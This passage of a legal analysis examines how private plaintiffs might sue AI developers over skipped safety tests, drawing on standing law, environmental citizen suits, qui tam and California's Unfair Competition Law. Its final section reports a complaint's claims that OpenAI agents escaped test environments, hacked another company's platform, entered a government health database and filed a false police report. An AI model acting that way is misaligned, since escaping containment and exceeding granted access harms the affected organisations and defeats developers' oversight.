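All of this assumes that someone can work out the probabilities. In the pesticide case, both sides used a quantitative model built by EPA's expert to estimate how many cancers the extra gas would cause. There is no accepted model for AI disasters. Public Citizen had data on real tyre failures and still lost because of errors in the statistics. An AI plaintiff would have no past catastrophes to count, and would have to defend a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point between two guesses, either of which might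 be wrong by a factor of ten.

The Second Circuit's approach would postpone this problem, because Baur did not need statistics to survive a motion to dismiss. A plaintiff who gets past that stage can usually demand documents from the defendant, and a developer's internal test results might be the best evidence of the risk. But the plaintiff would still have to prove standing later.

Courts have allowed some suits over widely shared harms, although a developer would also argue that a danger to everyone is a matter for politicians. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, even though climate change affects the entire world. The D.C. Circuit cited that decision in the tyre case for the rule that standing is "not to be denied simply because many people suffer the same injury", and explained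 that when an accident hurts thousands of people, each of them suffers a separate injury. The same would be true of a disaster that killed a tenth of the population. But the Supreme Court gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" because it was a state with its own coastline to protect, and a resident who sued an AI developer would not get the same treatment.

*Massachusetts* also helps plaintiffs when several developers contribute to the danger. Cleaner American cars would not stop the seas from rising, but the Court was satisfied that they could reduce the state's injury to some extent, as Bradley and Young note in *Standing and Probabilistic Injury*. So if five developers each add to the risk of a disaster, a plaintiff should not have to stop all five.

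The comparison with climate change fails if an order against one developer only moves the risk elsewhere. Customers who lose access to an untested model may switch to another one, and a competitor may hurry its next release to win them. In the tyre case, the D.C. Circuit told Public Citizen to show a "substantial probability" that carmakers would do no more than the rule required and that drivers would heed the warning lights. A plaintiff suing an AI developer would need similar evidence about rival developers. The plaintiff's case would be strongest if those rivals had run the test that the defendant skipped, because customers who switched would then move to a safer model.

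### Executives' estimates and the cost of precautions

The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November 2026 quote AI executives' estimates of catastrophic risk. *Baur* offers some support for this tactic, because the Second Circuit gave weight to the Department of Agriculture's own statements that downed cattle were among those most likely to be infected and that inspectors might miss the disease. A company would also struggle to dismiss a fear as speculative if its chief executive had publicly expressed it.

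But the department's statements were about the practice that Baur wanted to ban. An executive who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent is usually talking about the whole industry over many years. In the worked example, such an estimate might help to establish the original 1.00 per cent, but it would not help to establish the 0.01 points that the breach added. A judge could also ask how the executive arrived at the number, and without an accepted method the executive may have no good answer. An internal memo about what the skipped test would probably have found in this particular model would be much better evidence. If public estimates started to help plaintiffs win cases, executives would also have a reason to stop giving them.

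Plaintiffs can also argue that money spent on precautions is an injury. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Clapper*, the surveillance case, but it had accepted a similar one three years earlier in *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010). As *Standing and Probabilistic Injury* recounts, farmers who grew conventional alfalfa challenged the government's decision to deregulate a variety genetically modified to tolerate a weedkiller. The farmers had taken measures to keep its genes out of their crops, and the Court held that the expense harmed them even if no contamination occurred.

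The risk in *Monsanto* was much easier to prove than the eavesdropping in *Clapper*. More than 3,000 farmers had already planted about 220,000 acres of the modified alfalfa, and a trial court had found a "reasonable probability" that it would contaminate other crops. In 2021 another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, held that the cost of a precaution counts as an injury only if the underlying risk is substantial. On that view, paying for a precaution doesn't help a plaintiff sue, because someone who can prove a substantial risk could sue without it. Bradley and Young would instead have judges ask whether the law generally regards the precaution as a sensible response to that type of risk, as it increasingly does with medical check-ups after exposure to toxic chemicals.

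A family that built a bunker because it feared AI would almost certainly lose under any of these approaches. A water company might do better if it paid for extra security after a developer released a model without a promised test of its hacking abilities, especially if criminals were already using the model to attack other utilities. The company would still have to show that it bought the security because of that model, not because of threats it already faced from other hackers and AI systems.

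## Could Congress let citizens sue, as environmental law does?

Congress could probably let citizens sue over broken AI safety duties, but in federal court the right would mostly help only people with a personal stake. The precedent is the citizen suit, which lets a private party enforce a public regulatory duty and is part of virtually all the major federal pollution statutes (Adelman and Reilly-Diakun, 2021, *Environmental Citizen Suits and the Inequities of Races to the Top*). Citizen suits work best when the breach is ongoing and the plaintiffs live near it, and a skipped AI safety test may meet neither condition.

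### How a citizen suit works

Section 505 of the Clean Water Act is the best-known model. Suppose a factory has a permit to release 10 kilograms of zinc a day into a river and releases 15. The U.S. Code's *Citizen suits* provision lets "any citizen" sue anyone "alleged to be in violation" of such a limit. According to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 33, §1365*, the Act limits the term "citizen" to a person or group with an interest that may be harmed, such as someone who fishes downstream.

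The Clean Water Act requires permit holders to measure their own discharges and report the results, so an angler who sues a factory does not have to sample the water. The factory's own report is often most of the proof. Coplan's *Citizen Litigants Citizen Regulators* lists this self-reporting among the reasons the Act suits private enforcement so well. AI developers publish frameworks and summaries, but nothing as easy to check as a reported discharge of 15 kilograms against a limit of 10.

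Before suing, the angler must notify the factory, the state and the EPA, then wait 60 days. This gives the factory time to comply and officials time to act. If the state or the EPA has already gone to court and is prosecuting the violation diligently, the angler cannot sue but may join the government's case if it is in federal court.

Judges check whether the government's own lawsuit is serious. In 1992 Laidlaw Environmental Services received notice of a citizen suit over its waste incinerator in South Carolina, and asked the state to sue it instead. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the two settled for $100,000 just before the notice period ran out. The trial judge held that the state had not diligently prosecuted Laidlaw, and let the citizens' case go ahead.

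If the angler wins, the *Clean Water Act* lets the judge order the factory to comply and "apply any appropriate civil penalties". The maximum is now more than $68,000 a day for each violation, so a three-month breach could cost over $6 million. California's frontier AI law, by contrast, caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. Clean Water Act penalties go to the US Treasury, and the angler can recover only the costs of the case, including reasonable fees for lawyers and experts. The Justice Department gets a copy of the complaint, and the judge cannot approve a settlement until the department has had 45 days to review the terms.

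One AI developer is already defending a citizen suit, although the suit concerns air pollution, not model safety. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accuses xAI of running gas turbines for a data centre in Southaven, Mississippi, without the required permits. It gave notice on 13 February 2026 and sued 60 days later, on 14 April, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's argument that the turbines were "mobile" and therefore exempt, and let the case continue, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reported. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

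### Suing over a danger instead of a breach

Congress went further for hazardous waste by letting people sue even if the defendant has broken no permit or regulation. Under section 7002 of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), they can sue anyone who has contributed to the handling or disposal of waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment" (U.S. Code, 2008). The plaintiff must give 90 days' notice of such a claim, compared with 60 for an ordinary violation (PolicyRisk, *§6972 Citizen Suits*).

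The harm must be serious, but "imminent" here does not mean immediate. According to a presentation from the Environmental Law Institute (2024), the plaintiff has to show a reasonable prospect of a threat "sometime fairly soon". In *Maine People's Alliance v. Mallinckrodt* (2006), a chemical plant had released mercury into the Penobscot River for years, and nobody knew how much damage it was doing. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld an order making a former owner of the plant pay for a scientific study. The equivalent for AI would be an order making a developer pay for a test it had skipped.

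The danger must still exist when the plaintiff sues. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western Inc* (1996), a restaurant company had cleaned up oil-contaminated soil on its land and sued the previous owners for the cost. The U.S. Supreme Court held that RCRA's citizen suit does not cover waste that is no longer dangerous or the cost of a past clean-up.

An endangerment clause would close a gap in the state AI laws, because it could cover a dangerous model whose developer had never promised to test it. But a judge would have to decide whether the model was dangerous, with far less science to rely on than there is for mercury. Plaintiffs would also still have to establish standing. The Maine plaintiffs had members who gave up activities on a particular river because of the mercury, but it is much harder to identify the people exposed to danger from an AI model.

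### Breaches that end before the suit begins

Gwaltney of Smithfield, a Virginia meat packer, repeatedly exceeded the limits in its Clean Water Act permit between 1981 and 1984. Two environmental groups sued a few weeks after the last reported violation, and a trial judge imposed a penalty of nearly $1.3 million. In *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), the Supreme Court held that section 505, the Act's citizen-suit provision, does not reach violations that are wholly in the past, because Congress wrote "to be in violation" rather than "to have violated". The plaintiff must allege in good faith that the violation is continuing or likely to recur.

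*Gwaltney* was based on the wording of a statute, so Congress can avoid the same result by wording a statute differently. In 1990 it amended the Clean Air Act to allow suits over past violations if there is evidence that the defendant has repeated them. If an AI statute required developers to run a test before release, a developer that skipped the test would violate the statute once, on release day, and a suit filed a month later would concern a past violation. Congress could instead prohibit developers from keeping an untested model on sale, so that the violation would continue every day until the developer ran the test or withdrew the model.

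Congress cannot solve the problem in *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) by changing a statute's wording, because the problem is constitutional. The reporting duty in that case closely resembles AI developers' duties to publish and report. A small Chicago manufacturer had failed since 1988 to file yearly reports on the hazardous chemicals it stored and released. When an environmental group gave notice in 1995 that it would sue, the company filed all the overdue reports before the waiting period ended, but the group sued anyway.

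The Supreme Court held that the group lacked standing even if the late reports had injured it, because nothing it asked for would make up for the delay. The penalties would go to the Treasury. An injunction would not help, since the company had already complied and the group did not allege that the company was likely to break the law again. The group also wanted its legal costs, but the expense of suing cannot give a plaintiff standing.

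An AI developer could take advantage of this by withholding a required report on a new model's risks until someone gave notice of a suit, then publishing it on the fifty-ninth day without paying anything. The public would finally get the report, but the developer would have little reason to publish the next one on time.

Plaintiffs have a better chance if the violation is continuing when they sue. A South Carolina incinerator exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995, and the trial judge imposed a $405,800 penalty despite finding no proof of damage to the river. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the plaintiffs had standing. They had to show harm to themselves, not to the environment, and it was enough that reasonable concerns about the pollution had stopped people nearby from fishing and swimming. The Court also held that a penalty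 paid to the Treasury can help the plaintiff, because it discourages the company from continuing. A company can't easily end such a case by complying after the suit begins, because it must make "absolutely clear" that the violation will not recur.

*Laidlaw* might help a school that had paid for an AI model and stopped using it after learning that the developer had skipped a safety test. The school would have given up something specific because of a reasonable concern about the breach. The case would help much less for the Ohio teacher from the earlier example, who worries about what a stranger might do with the same model.

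### Information, qui tam and the cash bounty

Plaintiffs who sue over a right to information, as in *FEC v. Akins*, do not have to predict a catastrophe. The voters in that case wanted the spending records of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying group, to evaluate candidates it might have helped. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they could sue.

Since *TransUnion*, plaintiffs have probably also needed a practical use for the information, which a hospital choosing between two models would have. More fundamentally, a developer that never ran a test has no results to disclose. Congress would do better to require a log of every promised test, recording when the developer ran it and how thoroughly, so that a blank entry would reveal the breach. The developer could still avoid a penalty by producing the log during the notice period, as the steel company did with its reports.

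A qui tam law lets a private person, called a relator, sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, even if the relator has not been injured. The main example is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government. A defendant who loses pays three times the government's loss plus penalties, and the relator usually gets 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery.

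Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer for Vermont's environmental agency, accused the agency of overstating its employees' hours to get more federal money. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court decided that relators have standing because Congress has assigned them part of the government's claim, which lets them sue over the money the government lost. The Court drew support from history, since English courts had heard such cases for centuries and the first Congress passed several qui tam statutes. Stevens still lost, because the Act does not let relators sue a state.

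It is less certain that Congress could use qui tam for a skipped safety test, which costs the government nothing and injures it only by breaking its law. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, accepted that kind of injury in *Stauffer v. Brooks Brothers* (2010), but the Supreme Court has never decided whether it is enough. Raymond Stauffer, a patent lawyer, had bought bow ties marked with expired patent numbers and sued for a penalty that he would share with the government. The chance to share a penalty can also encourage suits over trivial mistakes. Relators filed hundreds of suits like Stauffer's, many over such mistakes, and in 2011 Congress took away the right to bring them.

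Congress need not pass a new law where the government is the customer. If a developer won a Pentagon contract by claiming to have run a test that it had skipped, an employee who knew could sue under the False Claims Act. Brook Jackson's case suggests that the government might then end the suit. Jackson, who had worked for a company that ran trial sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, used the Act to challenge the scientific integrity of the trials. The government at first declined to join, then asked the court to end the case, arguing that the claims lacked merit and conflicted with public health policy. On 13 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal. "A relator [the private person suing] may bring the suit", wrote Willett (2026), but the government "retains the right to seek to end it".

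The simplest idea is for Congress to pay citizens who sue and win. Cass Sunstein, a law professor, proposed such a cash bounty in *What's Standing After Lujan?* (1992) to give plaintiffs a personal stake in the case. *Lujan* left some room for this, because Justice Scalia distinguished the conservation groups' suit from one in which Congress had offered a bounty. But in *Stevens* he explained that the prospect of a reward is not enough by itself, since a person who bets on the outcome of a lawsuit also has money at stake but does not gain standing that way.

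A flat $10,000 reward for any citizen who proves that a developer skipped a test would therefore probably fail. A $10,000 share of a penalty that the developer owes to the government has a better chance, because the citizen would be suing over the government's injury and not only for a reward.

### The objection from executive power

Even if citizens have standing, a developer can argue that Congress had no power to let them enforce the law. Article II of the Constitution gives the executive power to the President, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Scalia, dissenting in *Laidlaw*, called a private plaintiff who seeks civil penalties a "self-appointed mini-EPA".

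In September 2024 this objection succeeded against qui tam for the only time so far. Clarissa Zafirov had accused her employer and related companies of Medicare fraud. Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, dismissed her case under the Appointments Clause, the part of Article II that governs how federal officers get their jobs. The Supreme Court defines an officer as someone who holds a continuing position established by law and exercises significant federal authority. Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) explains that Mizelle thought relators such as Zafirov met both conditions, although no President, court or department head had appointed them.

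The Constitutional Accountability Center's *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* replies that a relator holds no government office, so there is nothing to appoint anyone to. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with much of this argument when it reversed Mizelle's ruling on 1 September 2026. A relator's role ends with the case, brings at most one payment and belongs to one particular person, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). The court therefore held that relators do not occupy a continuing position. It did not decide whether they exercise significant authority.

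The Eleventh Circuit sent the case back to Mizelle to consider whether qui tam violates two other parts of Article II, the clause about faithful execution and the one that vests executive power in the President. Every other federal appeals court to reach the question has upheld qui tam. But Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* notes that Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett have expressed interest in the constitutional arguments against it. In May 2026, the Supreme Court declined to take up the issue. Similar challenges are pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, and the Justice Department has intervened in the Fifth to defend qui tam.

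The same department is attacking environmental citizen suits. In June 2026 it asked Judge Brown to dismiss the NAACP's suit against xAI. Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* explains that, on the department's theory, the government could end such a suit whenever it conflicted with federal priorities, national security or the public interest. The department had never before argued in court that it had this power, according to *DOJ hits citizen enforcement as it retreats from pollution cases* (King, 2026). Justice Kennedy had written in *Laidlaw* that citizen suits raise "difficult and fundamental" questions about executive power, and Harvard professor Richard Lazarus told Fortune (2026) that environmental lawyers had been "waiting basically 26 years for this shoe to drop". *Quick Takes*, from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, says that no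 court had adopted the core of the department's argument and that the argument departs from the government's past positions.

Brown rejected the request on 19 October, ruling that the EPA could join the case but not end it. Four days later the government asked her to declare that the suit could not proceed over its objection, citing the military's use of Grok, xAI's model, as Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reported. In her ruling on xAI's own motion, Brown reasoned that citizen plaintiffs sue in their own names over harm to themselves, so "they are not exercising the federal government's executive power". That seems a good answer for people who breathe the turbines' exhaust, but it would be weaker if Congress let uninjured people collect penalties for a skipped AI test, because they would have only the public's interest to assert.

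Relators can sue without an injury of their own, and the government's power to dismiss their cases weakens the objection that they usurp executive power. But that power also leaves them dependent on the administration in office. Citizen plaintiffs are more independent, but they need an injury. Independence could matter a great deal for AI, because an administration that relies on a developer's model for military work has a reason to protect that developer.

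### Who sues, and with what results

Private plaintiffs sue polluters much less often than their supporters or critics tend to suggest. Adelman and Reilly-Diakun studied Justice Department data on environmental cases from 2001 to 2016 and found that only 18 per cent were enforcement actions against private parties. Most were suits against the government, often over its rules or procedures. The Clean Water Act attracted the most citizen suits against private parties, but there were only 170 in 16 years, or about 11 a year. State and federal authorities took about 10,500 enforcement actions over the same period. Roughly 19,000 facilities had permits.

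Plaintiffs mostly filed citizen suits in states that already had strong environmental programmes and public support for them, although supporters describe the suits as insurance against lax officials. In *Organized Interests in Private Enforcement*, Gardner (2025) studied the notices that plaintiffs must send before suing under the Clean Water Act and found that citizen suits depend on the presence of interest groups, so a legal right to sue does little where nobody is organised to use it.

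These figures probably understate the effect of citizen suits. If a company complies after getting a notice, as in *Steel Co.*, there may be no lawsuit to count. Reddy (2022), in *No Accounting for Accountability?*, also points to the assumptions Adelman and Reilly-Diakun had to make when they sorted the cases. Still, so few suits target polluters that sorting the cases differently would be unlikely to show that private plaintiffs are the main enforcers.

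In a larger study of more than 25,000 civil suits filed between 1988 and 2022, researchers judged litigation to be an effective but underused way to enforce environmental law (described in Brown University 2024). They also found that environmental groups concentrated more on conservation disputes in particular places than on wider threats to health, such as toxic pollution and unsafe drinking water. This is discouraging for AI, because its dangers are spread across the whole population rather than tied to a place that a local group would defend.

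Legal fees also influence which breaches people pursue. In California, a few organisations and even fewer law firms regularly sue over stormwater from industrial sites. National Law Review's *A Cottage Industry* (2026) describes this as a "recurring, fee-driven litigation model". Firms like these would probably be good at noticing that a developer had missed a deadline for publishing a report, but they would have less reason to spend a year and hire several expensive experts to prove that it had run its weapons test badly.

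Qui tam offers larger rewards and draws on people with inside knowledge. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor, examined about 4,000 qui tam suits in studies published in 2012 and 2013. The Justice Department joined roughly a quarter of them. Most of the suits it joined recovered money, while most of the others recovered nothing. Help from government lawyers must explain some of that gap, but Engstrom's analysis suggests the department was also fairly good at choosing strong cases. To do the same for AI, the department would need staff who could tell a serious complaint about a safety test from a weak one.

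### A citizen-suit clause for AI

Two recent AI measures provide for private lawsuits, but only after harm, so neither would let someone sue over a skipped safety test that has not yet hurt anyone. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, lets a person who "suffers an injury in fact" from a violation sue for an injunction, damages and legal fees. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let individuals and attorneys general sue over harm from defective AI products.

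A federal citizen-suit clause meant to work before anyone is harmed might have the parts below. The right-hand column shows how a federal court would probably respond to each under current law.

| The clause in plain words | Would a federal court accept it? |
|---|---|
| A developer may not keep a frontier model on sale or in use while a test that it promised remains undone. | Yes. This wording makes the breach a continuing one, which avoids the problem in *Gwaltney*. |
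| Anyone whose health, property or business the breach threatens may sue. | Yes, but each plaintiff must still prove an injury. Customers and competitors would find this much easier than ordinary residents. |
| The plaintiff must give the developer and the government 60 days' notice, and may not sue while the government is diligently prosecuting the same breach. | Yes. Environmental plaintiffs have followed similar rules for decades. |
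| The court may order the developer to run the test or withdraw the model. | Yes, for a plaintiff who faces an imminent and substantial risk or a continuing financial loss. |
| The developer pays a daily penalty to the Treasury. | Yes, if the breach is continuing when the suit begins. Probably not if the developer complied during the notice period. |
| Anyone may demand the developer's log of promised tests, and sue if it refuses. | Probably, for someone with a practical use for the log. |
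| Anyone may sue over a model that may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to human life, even if the developer has broken no other rule. | Congress may create the claim, but most plaintiffs would probably lack standing. |
| Anyone may sue for the penalty on the government's behalf and keep a quarter of it. The government may take over the case or ask the court to dismiss it. | Perhaps. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a relator can sue when the government has lost no money, or whether qui tam violates Article II. |
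| Any citizen who wins receives $10,000, whether or not the government has a claim. | Not as a basis for standing, after *Stevens*. |
| The losing developer pays the plaintiff's reasonable legal and expert fees. | Yes, but the hope of recovering fees does not give anyone standing. |

The qui tam provision is legally one of the riskiest, but it could be the most useful. The people most likely to know about a skipped test are the developer's employees, who usually have no injury to sue over until the company punishes them for speaking up. An employee who received a quarter of a $1 million penalty would get $250,000, which might not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. At the Clean Water Act's daily rate, the penalty for a year-long breach would be about $25 million, and the employee's share of more than $6 million would be a serious incentive, provided the government did not ask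 the court to dismiss the case.

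## Can uninjured people sue in state court instead?

Sometimes they can. Article III binds only federal courts, so a state can let anyone sue over a broken safety duty, even if it has not hurt them. But many states have their own injury requirements, and none of the three states with frontier AI laws lets uninjured people sue over a skipped safety test. In California, where most leading developers are headquartered, the best substitute is a general law against unfair business practices. Private plaintiffs who use it must have lost money or property, and four nonprofits are now testing how indirect that loss can be.

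### State courts set their own rules

In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), taxpayers and a teachers' association had convinced Arizona's courts that the state's method of leasing minerals under school land broke a federal law. The mining companies that held the leases appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court. The plaintiffs hoped that better leases would lower taxes or bring schools more money, which was too speculative a benefit to let them sue in federal court. The Supreme Court held that Arizona's courts could hear their case anyway, because "the constraints of Article III do not apply to state courts". The Court could also hear the companies' appeal, because the state ruling threatened their leases. An AI developer that lost to an uninjured resident in state court could likewise appeal to the Supreme Court on a federal defence, even though the resident could not have started the case in federal court.

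State courts don't have to follow the federal test for who can sue, and their rules differ. Texas courts follow it closely. New York's highest court has generally required people who challenge land-use decisions to show a harm different from the public's. North Carolina is more permissive, as *Committee to Elect Dan Forest v. Employees Political Action Committee* (2021) shows. In that case, a candidate sued over an attack advertisement that lacked a disclosure required by statute. Although he had won the election, the state's supreme court let the case go ahead because the legislature had given candidates a right to sue and the state constitution did not require any further injury.

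A defendant can often move a case from state to federal court, a step called removal. Under the federal removal statute, a judge who then finds that an uninjured plaintiff lacks standing must send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), drivers sued a car park operator in an Illinois court for printing card expiry dates on receipts. The company removed the case, then asked the federal judge to dismiss it because nobody had been harmed. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ordered the case back to state court.

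A developer that removed the case from state to federal court would have to argue, to keep it there, that its model had injured the plaintiffs or put them at imminent risk, which plaintiffs normally have to show themselves. It would also need a ground for removal. A defendant generally cannot remove a case merely because the parties come from different states if one of the defendants is based in the state where the plaintiff sued, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. If the plaintiffs rely only on California law, a defence based on federal law is not usually enough either.

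### Losing money under California's Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice that another statute prohibits usually counts as "unlawful", so plaintiffs can use the UCL to sue over violations of other laws. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described a suit in which plaintiffs accused OpenAI of effectively practising psychotherapy without a licence. The UCL also covers a company that "proposes to engage" in a forbidden practice, so a judge can act before the practice begins. Private plaintiffs can get an injunction and the return of money they lost, but not damages or civil penalties.

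Some plaintiffs who have already been harmed use the UCL to prevent further harm. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who stalked her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that she wants an order stopping ChatGPT from providing therapy, because the man is due for release from custody and might use it again.

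Until 2004, people with no such injury could also sue on behalf of the general public. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation* (Progressive Policy Institute, October 2025), Goldberg and Hansen describe lawyers suing travel agents that had left their licence numbers off websites and nail salons that used one bottle of polish for several customers. They say small businesses settled because they faced the threat of a fine for every violation. But only government lawyers can collect fines under the UCL, so the cost of a defence was probably a bigger reason. Goldberg and Hansen also cite a suit over Subway's short "foot-long" sandwiches, but it dates from 2013 and cannot have contributed to the public anger they describe.

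Since California's voters approved Proposition 64 in November 2004, a private plaintiff must have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" because of the challenged practice. This is stricter in some ways than Article III, which also covers non-financial injuries, such as no longer being able to enjoy a river.

The California Supreme Court has nevertheless accepted small and indirect losses. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), customers had bought locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts or had been partly assembled abroad. The locks worked, but the court held that a customer who relied on the label, and would not otherwise have bought the lock, had lost money. A school might make the same argument if it bought an AI subscription because the developer had promised to test each model for dangerous capabilities. The school would not need to prove that the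 model was dangerous, but it would have to show that it relied on the promise, and few customers read a frontier AI framework before they subscribe.

*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) gave advocacy groups their own way to sue. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors who referred too many patients outside its network. The association's staff spent about 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising doctors and preparing materials for them. The court held unanimously that this time was worth money and that losing it could satisfy Proposition 64. The group needed a genuine mission that existed before the dispute, and must have spent the time responding to a threat to that mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit did not count.

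The research institute that paid its engineers to run a test that a developer had skipped would probably lack standing in federal court. Under *Aetna*, it might be able to sue in state court, provided that checking AI models was already part of its work and it did not run the test mainly to support a lawsuit.

But *Aetna* may be open to challenge. In Proposition 64, voters declared their intent to stop lawyers from suing without a client "injured in fact under the standing requirements of the United States Constitution". A year after *Aetna*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in the mifepristone case that a group cannot create standing for itself by spending money. A developer could therefore argue that California's rule should become stricter too. However, the California Supreme Court has the final word on what the UCL means, and lower state courts must follow *Aetna* until that court changes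 the rule.

### Could a private plaintiff borrow SB 53?

If the institute has standing, it could argue that skipping the test violated SB 53 and was therefore "unlawful" under the UCL. The developer would reply that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general, who alone can recover SB 53's civil penalties.

The California Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998). A private company accused a supermarket chain of selling cigarettes to children, which was a crime. The chain argued that only public officials could enforce the tobacco laws, which gave private parties no right to sue. The court held that the UCL supplied that right. The legislature could have barred the UCL claim, but creating a public enforcement scheme was not enough to do so. Proposition 64 later changed who can bring a UCL claim, but a claim can still be based on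 a law that gives private parties no right to sue.

SB 53's wording seems to favour the institute. The restriction applies to civil penalties, and the institute would seek an injunction. Remedies under the UCL add to those in other laws unless the legislature expressly provides otherwise. California's 2018 consumer privacy law expressly rules out using a violation as the basis for a private suit under any other law, but SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

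California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, has no enforcement provision of its own. LawAI, a legal research group, expects it to be enforced through the UCL, probably at the attorney general's discretion. Connecticut's 2026 AI act, which includes protections for whistleblowers at frontier developers, takes a different approach. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it makes enforcement authority under the state's unfair trade practices law exclusive, which should leave private plaintiffs much less room to base claims under that law on violations of the act.

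The developer's best argument may be that the court should decline to hear the case, which California courts can do when a UCL plaintiff is effectively asking them to regulate an industry. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), residents accused a chain of nursing homes of employing too few nurses. A state appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision not to hear the case, because the state's health regulator was better suited to work out the required staffing for each home.

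That objection would be weak if a developer had skipped a test, since the judge could order the developer to do what it had promised. It would be stronger if the developer had run the test badly, because the judge would have to assess the quality of the testing. Even then, the developer would have trouble naming a California regulator with the powers and expertise to make that assessment instead.

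### The suit to freeze frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued five AI companies in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the consumer group that lost the tyre case; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Irreplaceable Education Fund; and Future Tech Insights, which calls itself the Alliance for Secure AI. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The complaint names seven legal entities, including two each for OpenAI and SpaceX.

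Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, as the lead lawyer. The other lawyers include Jason Harrow of Gerstein Harrow and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

The complaint opens with an incident in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI did not discover this until days later. The complaint also describes agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to police in Philadelphia. It then quotes the companies' own warnings. In a filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic told investors that an AI catastrophe might cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. This helps the plaintiffs because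 courts are more willing to grant an injunction when money could not repair the damage.

The plaintiffs attack five business practices, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or a superintelligence that would surpass them;
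- releasing powerful models despite the risk of a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into other people's computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to keep under control.

The nonprofits want an injunction with two parts, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day of the complaint. The second would stop the companies from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

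The suit goes far beyond making developers keep their promises, because none of the five practices is a failure to follow a published safety framework. Its main legal theory is that the practices create a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes as harm to public health and enjoyment. In California, a private person who sues directly over a public nuisance must have suffered some special injury. By suing under the UCL instead, the nonprofits can argue that they need only have lost money or property.

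The advocacy groups suing the AI companies claim to have lost money or property by diverting resources from other planned work to deal with threats from the companies' models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). This claim closely follows *Aetna*. The groups must show that they spent staff time or money responding to the practices they are suing over, not just to AI risk in general, and that they would have spent it even without a lawsuit. They must also connect the loss to each defendant, since time spent helping schools deal with one company's chatbot would hardly justify an order against the other four. They cannot rely on harm to their members, because the California Supreme Court decided in 2009 that a group suing under the UCL must have suffered a loss itself.

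The Alliance for Secure AI may not have the easiest case. It exists to deal with AI risk, so a developer could say the Alliance had planned to spend money on that anyway. A children's charity that abandoned another project to respond to a new model could show a clearer loss. The best plaintiffs might be the organisations that AI agents hacked, such as Hugging Face, the AI company whose platform OpenAI's agents broke into in July. They presumably paid people to investigate and repair the damage, but none has joined the suit.

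Standing is only the first obstacle. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the complaint's evidence of safety failures persuasive but thinks the injunction will be much harder to win. He objects that the complaint tends to treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as proof that developers cannot control them. He notes that nobody can predict aircraft or medicines perfectly, but society permits them because people can still test, monitor and limit them.

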